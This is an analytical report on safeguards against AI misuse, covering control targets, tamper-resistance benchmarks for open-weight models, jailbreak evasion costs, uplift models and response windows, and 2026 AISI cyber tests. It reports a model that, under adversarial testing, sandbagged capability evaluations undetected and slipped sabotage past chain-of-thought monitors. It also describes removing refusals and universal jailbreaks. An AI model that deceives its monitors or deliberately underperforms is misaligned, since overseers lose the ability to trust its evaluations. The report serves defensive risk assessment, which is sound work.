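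According to the summary that the research organisation FAR.AI published with the December 2025 talk by AISI's Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The summary doesn't explain how the figure was measured, and the transcript of the talk doesn't contain it. Davies said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights directly. If the figure refers to time, as his other comparisons do, seven hours of expert work on a closed system would correspond to 28 minutes on an open one. Even that would understate the difference, because one person can remove an open model's refusals and share the altered copy, which the developer can't patch.

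Researchers have tried to train models whose refusals resist removal. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models, none larger than about 8 billion parameters, to nine kinds of tampering, and counted only results where the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Every model ended up above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, though at least one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already scored 0.64 before any tampering. In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

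They then applied seven published defenses to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. A defense called TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, yet most of the harmfulness remained. Results were better against a deliberately weakened attack, where a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That could be useful on a hosted service, where the developer limits what customers can train, but it is much less useful for published weights, because attackers are free to use stronger attacks.

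Claims about new defenses against hostile fine-tuning deserve suspicion. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best defenses last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data leaves less to expose if someone removes its refusals. *TamperBench* covers only refusals, so its poor results aren't evidence against filtering. But filtering has limits, according to the Frontier Model Forum: much dangerous knowledge is also useful, a model may infer what was left out from what remains, and a user can supply the missing material in a prompt or through fine-tuning. The last limit matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't see or restrict users' prompts or fine-tuning. AISI rates a range of techniques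 for managing open-weight risk, but describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses and says that no current solution offers a hard guarantee.

Under the control target, a developer publishing weights should plan on an E of about zero. The condition R ≤ T then becomes R0 ≤ T, so the model must be safe enough with no refusals. Filtering can still help meet that condition because it lowers R0. Before release, the developer should itself remove the refusals and measure what the model can do, since a bad result after release would come too late to act on.

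### Which changes need a new measurement first

The developer of a closed model should re-measure the model's KCI before making any change that alters the weights, removes a safeguard layer, transfers one to another company, or lets the model do more on a single instruction. These changes include fine-tuning, new cloud platforms, trusted-user programmes, new tools and longer agent runs. The developer should also re-measure whenever a trusted-user programme's membership grows severalfold. If the developer only sells more ordinary accounts on the same terms, re-measurement can wait for the next scheduled test, although this adds people who may search for jailbreaks.

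Exemptions from retention require a new estimate of E without the stored logs, and a KCI that doesn't improve merely because the developer is looking at fewer conversations. Real-time blocking doesn't need to be retested.

Expert red-teaming of every customer's tuned model would be too expensive. It would be cheaper for experts to test the external classifiers once, paired with a version of the model that refuses nothing. If that system meets the control target, a customer can't push E below the target by weakening refusals alone, and each tuned model needs only an automated comparison with the original to catch other changes. If the system misses the target, the developer is relying on refusals that fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples may remove, and shouldn't offer fine-tuning on that model until the classifiers are better.

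## How growing capabilities raise the protection needed

Safeguards can also become inadequate without weakening, when the model behind them becomes more dangerous. In the running example, doubling R0 to 20T raises the control target from 90% to 95%, and safeguards that still remove 90% leave 2T.

The extra protection is harder to achieve than it appears from those percentages. Safeguards can let through at most T/R0 of the harm, so each doubling of R0 halves that share, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Raising protection from 90% to 95% therefore means stopping half of the harm that currently gets past every layer. Much of that harm probably comes from the attackers who are best at evading safeguards.

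### What raises R0 after a launch test

A launch test measures what the model can do with the testers' budget, tools and skill. Attackers may have more of each, and tools and know-how tend to improve while the model is available.

Budget is the easiest factor to study. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an agent with more tokens can try more approaches. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computation added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. Returns diminish but continue beyond the testers' budget. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the same price per token, a run ten times longer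 would cost about $850, which many criminal groups could afford.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports GPT-5.5's results on six tasks that AISI estimated would take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five. Without the limit, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The results also depend on the scaffold, which AISI keeps simple so that it can compare models over time. AISI says this understates what the models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that a person steering the agent could also improve its performance. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who could step in whenever the model got stuck.

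Testers may also fail at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. If users later find better ways of working with the model, R0 appears to rise, although the model had the same ability all along. The control target was too low whether the model improved or the developer learned more about it.

Developers also update models without changing their names. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, averaging 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version of the same model completed it in six of ten. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models with success rates near 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, one no model had completed before, in three of ten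 attempts, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The largest jumps in capability come with new models. If a developer protects a new model with safeguards built for its predecessor, earlier tests of those safeguards provide little evidence of whether they are still sufficient. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, and AISI's recent tests suggest that it needed to.

### The 2026 trend in AISI's cyber tests

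AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes an expert. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI was unsure whether they marked a new, faster trend.

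The doubling time is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one earlier model still gives a figure close to 4.7 months, between 4.1 and 5.0. A bigger problem is that the test has become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so the test can't measure how much more the model can do.

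Nobody knows how to convert a longer time horizon into expected harm. The table shows how much the results depend on the conversion used. Its figures are for a hypothetical developer who starts at an R0 of 10T and releases new models for a year to keep pace with the frontier.

| Horizon doubles every | Assumed effect on R0 | Minimum E after a year | Residual risk if E stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
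| 8 months | Grows with the square root of the horizon | 94.1% | 1.7T |
| 8 months | Grows in proportion to the horizon | 96.5% | 2.8T |
| 4.7 months | Grows with the square root of the horizon | 95.9% | 2.4T |
| 4.7 months | Grows in proportion to the horizon | 98.3% | 5.9T |

Both assumptions could be wrong. R0 might barely change for a while and then jump when a model can complete a whole attack instead of most of one.

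AISI's latest results look more like a jump. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in every run they completed.

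| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
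| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The speed surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which is appropriate for estimating R0 but means the results don't measure residual risk. Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be in practice. Help Net Security notes that the network had no human defenders, lacked some Windows protections and ran software whose latest patches predated September. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating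 the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the result provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Irregular, a private testing company, also found that Astra's gains were uneven. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. R0 may therefore have risen sharply between the two models if attackers mainly need help finding a way in, but much less if they mainly need help staying undetected. A KRI that averages all cyber skills would hide which skills improved, so a developer needs separate scores for the skills real attackers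 most need help with.

### When a more capable model is harder to monitor

Greater capability can also lower E. Models such as Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text with software that looks for signs of harmful behavior. In its safety overview of 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors.

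These findings came largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The evasion results therefore show that the model can avoid monitors when told to, not that it does so in ordinary use. Even so, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

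For misuse, the adversarial condition is fairly realistic, because a malicious customer would want the monitor to fail. The result on deliberate underperformance could also affect R0. If a model can deliberately do badly on a capability test without being noticed, the developer may underestimate the KRI and set the control target too low. OpenAI observed such underperformance only when it pushed the model to underperform, but a developer can no longer rule it out just by reading the model's reasoning.

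Weaker monitoring doesn't necessarily make the whole system less safe. Taken at face value, the cyber jailbreak results mean that refusals let through 41% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If monitoring caught half of what remained for Sol but only a quarter for Astra, the share getting past both layers would still fall from 20.5% to about 6.4%. But R0 would then only have to rise by a factor of 3.2 to cancel the improvement, compared with 4.8 if monitoring had stayed as good as before.

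Future models may be even harder to monitor. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that can run the same internal layers repeatedly, so that a model does more of its processing without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI's lead and taking the technique further. Developers that have relied on reading a model's reasoning would then need other safeguards to compensate.

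### When other tools catch up

A jailbreak can also become less valuable as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by comparing what a jailbreak provides with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if the jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could. The same output today would add nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

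Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Claude Fable 5's safeguards. It aims to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting defenders find and fix flaws that those models can already find. A competitor's release can therefore change what Anthropic wants its classifiers to block.

That can happen quickly. AISI tested GPT-5.5 within weeks of its report on Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports success rates on expert-level cyber tasks of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a difference within the margin of error. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was generally available, whereas Mythos was not. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers couldn't freely use all the capabilities AISI had measured. Open-weight models are a better guide to which capabilities are available without protection.

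How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber tasks, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

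If a lag of six to seven months held for Astra, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear in March or April 2027. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain the capability shown in AISI's latest test during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Current open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

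### Why a smaller contribution can accompany greater total risk

Once an open-weight model has caught up with a closed one, the closed model's safeguards often matter less, and its developer might argue that it can lower its control target. Suppose a closed model has an R0 of 10T, its safeguards remove 90% of that risk, and attackers have no alternative. The residual risk is T. Then someone publishes an equally capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove. Attackers who couldn't get past the closed model's safeguards switch to the open one, and total risk rises tenfold, to about 10T. The closed model's marginal risk falls to nearly zero, because anyone who jailbreaks it could have used the open model instead.

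In that situation, tightening or loosening the closed model's safeguards would change the amount of harm very little. But if the tolerance covers harm from AI as a whole, total harm may still far exceed it. Reducing total risk would then require better defenses for potential victims, or stopping the next such model from being published.

The argument is much weaker when the alternative is another closed model. Suppose two companies' models have equally serious jailbreaks. Each company could correctly say that fixing its own would achieve nothing because attackers would use the other's, and this reasoning would justify leaving both in place. But if both companies fixed their jailbreaks, attackers could use neither. A developer should therefore not count another company's failing safeguards as part of the background risk.

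Log4Shell is also an unusually favorable example. The jailbreak lost its value partly because defenders learned about the flaw and could fix it. A second model that can carry out a whole attack gives attackers another option without automatically protecting potential victims.

Defenders can use the new models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend against the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Papadatos considers this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware group can, he told The Next Web. Papadatos has the stronger argument where organisations are slow to update their systems, and attacks on these organisations would often do the most harm.

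Marginal risk helps developers decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor reason to lower the control target for all models, because open models don't match every capability at once. A frontier developer will usually offer some abilities that no unprotected model matches for several months. The target for an older model might reasonably fall once open models have matched it and defenders have adapted, while the developer's newest model may need a higher target.

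### When to reopen the control target

The clearest reason to reopen a control target is that a model can complete a kind of attack its predecessor never could, as happened between Sol and Astra. A developer shouldn't wait for the average score to cross its threshold if the new ability removes an obstacle that had prevented serious harm. The target should also be reopened when the original model crosses the KRI threshold with a larger budget, better tools or better elicitation, even if the developer hasn't released a new version.

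A KRI based only on success rates can miss a large fall in cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run against AISI's network, but the median cost fell from $429 to $168, so the same money now buys about two and a half times as many successful runs. The KRI should therefore record cost as well as success. Once a model scores close to 100%, the developer also needs a harder test, and until it has one, it should assume that R0 may still be rising.

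Small changes in a score don't justify a new target by themselves. If an update raises successes from three in ten to six in ten, the developer should run more attempts before changing the target. The developer should also review the target when an open-weight model catches up, but lower it only for the capabilities that the open model matches, and only after checking whether defenders have adapted.

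OpenAI followed a similar rule for its internal security in August 2026. After determining that Astra models might have critical cyber capability, it required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving them. It kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until they met the new requirements. A developer can similarly restrict the affected capability of a model already on sale until its safeguards meet the higher target.

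## From a broken safeguard to risk above tolerance

A developer that plans to repair its safeguards, or to restrict the model until they are good enough, needs to know how quickly it must act. The response window (L) is the time between a safeguard's failure and the moment risk exceeds the tolerance. The window may last months if attackers need the model's help throughout a long project, or almost no time if they need a single answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the window. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

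### From evasion cost to expected harm

The example concerns novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their work counts as an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it.

The developer first measures evasion cost, the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Threat experts write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Red team members then try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). The developer then plots a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after each hour. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep working, but the developer adds the time they would have needed to get a replacement account, which a separate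 team measures.

An uplift model then converts evasion cost into expected harm. It has the following inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Threat experts |
| W | Time an attacker is willing to invest, with probability density f(t) | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
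| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| C(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to have r requests answered | Red team |

Clymer and colleagues write T for W and E for C, but those letters already stand for the risk tolerance and the share of harm that safeguards remove. With the letters changed, the model consists of four equations, in which p_post(t) is the chance of success with the protected assistant and the integrals run over all possible durations:

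1. U(post) = R(post) − R(none)
2. R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
3. R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
4. p_post(r/Q + C(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every number of requests r

The integrals average the chance of success over attackers who persist for different lengths of time. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and then multiplying by D gives the expected damage per year. The uplift, U, is the damage that the protected assistant adds to what would have happened anyway.

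The second equation uses p_none where the paper prints p_pre, apparently by mistake, since the paper's definitions call for p_none. As printed in the paper, the equation would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one, so the uplift could never be above zero, however weak the safeguards were.

U(post) corresponds to the residual risk R. Replacing p_post with p_pre in the third equation gives U(pre), the uplift without safeguards, which corresponds to R0. The share of harm removed is E = 1 − U(post)/U(pre). Unlike a block rate, E reflects how much the safeguards delay a whole project and how many attackers abandon it as a result.

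### A 20-day project that takes 70 days

To illustrate the fourth equation, suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. With the unprotected model, the project takes 100/5 = 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another half a day per request, C(100) is 50 days and the project takes 70. An attacker who has worked for 70 days with the protected model therefore has the same chance of success as one who has worked for 20 days with the unprotected model.

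A universal jailbreak removes most of that delay. If it cuts evasion time to ten minutes per request, C(100) falls to about 17 hours, or two working days, and the project takes 22 days.

In this model, safeguards only delay success, so their value depends on how soon attackers give up. Suppose nobody succeeds without the AI's help, and attackers have a fixed chance of success once they have all 100 answers and none before. After the first two weeks, they give up at a constant rate and keep trying for another m days on average. A delay of 50 days then removes a fraction 1 − e^(−50/m) of the harm.

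| Average persistence after two weeks (m) | Harm removed by a 50-day delay | Delay needed to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 96% | 35 days |
| 30 days | 81% | 69 days |
| 60 days | 57% | 138 days |

The same red-team result would meet a 90% control target against impatient attackers but fall far short of it against patient ones. A developer can keep improving its measurement of C, but it has no comparable test for W, so it has to ask experts to guess.

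Half a day per request is in the range of one developer's results. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, or about six hours per question. After seven answers, the eighth took at least three more hours. At three hours each, 100 requests would take 300 hours, or about 37 eight-hour days.

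However, the challenge used earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed, and an automated grader told participants how good their answers were, which is help a real attacker wouldn't have.

If a jailbreak is truly universal, most of the effort goes into finding it, before the model gives its first answer. Davies reported that an expert took seven hours to break a leading system's biological safeguards. That would add about a day to a 20-day project, which would deter almost nobody. Clymer and colleagues want red team members to be more skilled than the average novice, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution. But even good safeguards would look nearly worthless if AISI's experts were the red team, while an estimate based on ordinary testers would miss the one person who finds a jailbreak and posts it. It would probably be more informative to measure the effort novices need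 separately from the chance of a public jailbreak than to look for testers of the right average skill.

Attackers can also spend money instead of time, which the model doesn't represent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, reports tests of four AI models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but even that amount is within the budget of the novice in the safety case.

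The other inputs are at least as uncertain. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

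Laboratory results don't translate directly into p either. In the uplift model, multiplying every chance of success by five multiplies the risk by five. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a laboratory study with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought laboratory skill was one of several obstacles.

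Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards or finding which input matters most. The argument is weaker when a developer compares a single estimate with T to decide whether to release an AI model.

### Simulating the day the safeguards fail

The four equations describe a system that stays the same. To find out how fast risk rises after a failure, Clymer and colleagues add a "what if" simulation:

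1. Attempts start at random times, spread evenly over the deployment.
2. Until a chosen day, each attacker's chance of success grows along the slow curve for the protected model.
3. On the chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. For each attacker under way, the simulation finds the point on the unprotected curve that matches the chance of success already reached.
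4. From that point, the chance grows along the faster, unprotected curve.
5. For each day, the simulation adds up the expected successes, multiplies them by the damage per success and then by 365. The result is the annualised risk, the harm a year would bring if every day were like that one.

They average the result over many runs.

In the 100-request example, an attacker who is 35 days into a 70-day project has 50 answers when the safeguards fail. The remaining 50 take ten days instead of 35, so the project ends on day 45. An attacker who starts on the day of the failure needs 20 days for the whole project. At first, risk rises because attackers already under way finish sooner or get further before they give up. It levels off once everyone still working has had the unprotected model from the start.

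With Clymer and colleagues' example parameters, risk passes the tolerance about three months after the jailbreak appears. They assume the developer needs one month to correct a dangerous deployment, and conclude that this is fast enough. That leaves about two months to notice the problem. Both periods are only illustrative, and the paper calls the one month arbitrary.

The published pseudo-code (a description of the program in plain steps) appears to double-count the progress attackers made before the failure, which would overstate the risk just after the failure and make the window too short. It also records an attacker's success on the day their time runs out, even if they had everything they needed weeks earlier, which would make the window too long.

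How quickly risk rises can depend heavily on when attackers strike. If attackers in the 100-request example strike as soon as they have the last answer, a safeguard failure immediately makes successes 3.5 times as frequent, because everyone under way starts to work 3.5 times faster. A developer whose risk had been 0.3T would exceed the tolerance the same day. The simulation's smooth rise therefore depends on attackers planning for a fixed period and then acting.

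### Calculating the response window

A simpler calculation shows what determines L. Suppose annualised risk is 0.2T when the safeguards fail, and rises in a straight line to 3T over 180 days. After t days it is

0.2T + (3T − 0.2T) × t/180.

Setting this equal to T gives t = 180 × 0.8/2.8, or about 51 days. For a starting risk Rs, a final risk Rf above T and a rise that takes H days, the general formula is

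L = H × (T − Rs)/(Rf − Rs).

| Risk at failure (Rs) | Final risk (Rf) | Length of rise (H) | Response window (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2T | 3T | 180 days | 51 days |
| 0.5T | 3T | 180 days | 36 days |
| 0.8T | 3T | 180 days | 16 days |
| 0.2T | 10T | 180 days | 15 days |
| 0.2T | 3T | 60 days | 17 days |

A safety margin at launch therefore also gives the developer more time to respond after a failure. A developer that launches with risk exactly at T has no response window. Greater capability shortens the window, because a more dangerous model has a higher Rf. Procedures that were fast enough for one model could therefore be too slow for its successor, even with the same team.

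The real curve won't be a straight line. L will be longer if risk rises slowly at first because attackers need time to hear about the jailbreak, and shorter if many attackers are already well into their projects.

The developer has to notice the failure, agree on a response and put it into effect within the window. With L at 51 days and a correction that takes 30, the developer has 21 days to notice the failure, which limits how long it can wait between tests.

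It also matters whether the tolerance applies to the annualised risk on each day or to the expected harm over a whole year. In the 51-day example, suppose the developer does nothing for 180 days and then restores the old safeguards. Annualised risk averages 1.6T over those 180 days, which produces 0.79T of expected harm. If risk then returned to 0.2T immediately, the other 185 days would add 0.1T, for a yearly total of 0.89T. The developer could therefore claim to have met its tolerance even though it left a broken safeguard in place for six months.

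Clymer and colleagues compare annualised risk with the threshold. This is the safer choice because a developer can't know in advance that only one failure will occur in the year, and two like this one would produce about 1.6T of expected harm.

### The argument that rests on the window

The safety case combines these estimates with three policies. The developer won't release a model whose estimated risk is above T, keeps testing the safeguards throughout deployment, and corrects a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this testing as a continuous signal of risk, which could come from the developer's own evaluations or from rewarding people who report jailbreaks.

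The top claim is that the protected assistant doesn't add more risk than T. It depends on all of the claims below.

| Claim | Proposed support | What could undermine it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route | Capability tests and expert judgment | A new tool or update opens another route |
| The developer corrects deployment within a month of seeing risk approach T | Written policies | No patch works, and the developer is reluctant to restrict a popular product |
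| The evaluations don't understate current risk, or risk a month ahead | Representative requests, skilled and well-paid testers, cautious estimates | Customers use versions of the system that the red team never tested |
| Estimated risk a month ahead is below T | The uplift model and simulation | Attackers change their behavior when a jailbreak appears |
| Safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment | The developer's commitments | Complaints about false alarms lead the developer to loosen a classifier |

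This structure makes disagreements easier to locate. A critic who accepts the red team's results but rejects the estimate of how long attackers persist can say exactly which claim fails as a result. But it doesn't supply missing evidence. The second claim rests on a promise, and several others rest mainly on expert judgment.

Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2025 report, without the arithmetic. The company considered it infeasible to make confident numerical statements about catastrophic risk, and argued instead that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Like Clymer and colleagues, it assumed that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, and expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It said it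 would investigate and act within 30 days if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument.

Anthropic's repair times are well within both the three-month and the 51-day windows. This makes the argument fairly convincing for slow harms, as long as the developer notices the jailbreak and attackers behave as they do in the model.

### How attackers may depart from the model

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. Making three of them cautious would take considerable work.

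The model treats attempts as independent, but in practice many attackers may rely on one workaround. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a subscription chatbot for criminals that is advertised as having no guardrails. The security company ThreatDown traced it to xAI's Grok.

Sharing a workaround doesn't change the expected number of successes if each attempt's chance of success stays the same. Twenty attempts with a 1% chance each give 0.2 expected successes whether they succeed separately or together. But sharing makes a year with several successes more likely, and those could cause more than D per success if they overwhelm emergency services or repair teams. A shared service also lowers C for everyone at once, so a red team whose members each work alone will overestimate C.

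The number of attempts may also change. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak changes neither how many people try nor when they start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: AI can make an attack more likely to succeed, increase the number of attacks, or let attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. Clymer and colleagues' equations include the first effect through p and hold a and D fixed. If a jailbreak in the 51-day example also doubled the number of attempts, risk would rise to 6T instead of 3T and L would fall to 25 days. If larger victims also raised the damage per success by half, risk would rise to 9T and L would fall to 16 days.

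Those figures probably overstate the effect of newcomers, who are often less skilled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models newcomers as a source of extra attempts. It assumes that AI draws lower-skilled people into the most difficult kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail and they succeed less often than existing attackers. Twice as many attempts would then cause less than twice the harm.

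Attackers may also choose when to use a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for others to discover and patch, while more capable models make better targets. An attacker with a private jailbreak may therefore have reason to save it, although someone else may find it in the meantime and cause it to be patched. The essay gives no count of hidden jailbreaks. But if attackers do wait, their attempts will cluster around the release of a more capable model rather than spread evenly over the year.

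The simulation also treats a jailbroken model as if it had no safeguards, an assumption that has become more realistic since 2025. Anthropic's early tests suggested it was too pessimistic, because most jailbreaks made answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest jailbreak it tested, run against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, reduced performance much less. The most capable configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, lost only 2% of its performance.

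### When a patch comes too late

A patch stops attackers from getting new answers through the jailbreak, but it doesn't take back the answers they already have. Suppose the developer in the 100-request example patches the jailbreak after 30 days. Getting all 100 answers takes 20 days with the jailbreak, so anyone who started before the safeguards failed, or within ten days afterwards, has had time to finish. The patch slows only those who started later. Someone with 60 answers needs 28 more days for the other 40, compared with eight if the jailbreak still worked. Annualised risk therefore stays above its level before the failure for some time after the patch, particularly if attackers share the answers with each other.

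Attackers might also collect answers faster than assumed in the model, where they make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from making more. That assumption is reasonable if they have to try out each answer before they know what to ask next. But an attacker who expects a patch has good reason to ask everything at once.

Anthropic estimates that public jailbreaks would work on one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker who needs help on 20 separate days, and can get it only while a jailbreak works, would take 100 to 200 days. An attacker who can collect everything in one day would wait at most ten days if the days with a working jailbreak came at regular intervals.

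Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. The company expects that attackers with months to spend would benefit far more from continued advice, but says it has no confident view on whether one session could be enough. If one session were enough, Anthropic would still expect its classifiers to reduce the risk, but with less confidence.

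Some harms may need only one answer or one run of an agent. Clymer and colleagues say that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in about five hours. Even Anthropic's fastest classifier changes take about a day, which would be too slow to stop an attack of that length.

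The time available to stop an agent from causing harm may be short enough to count in messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a "harm window" within a single session, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it has carried out the attacker's overall goal. In one of its examples, a monitor's alarm at message 25 deserves credit, but an alarm at message 71 comes after the harm is complete. Only safeguards that block automatically can act that quickly.

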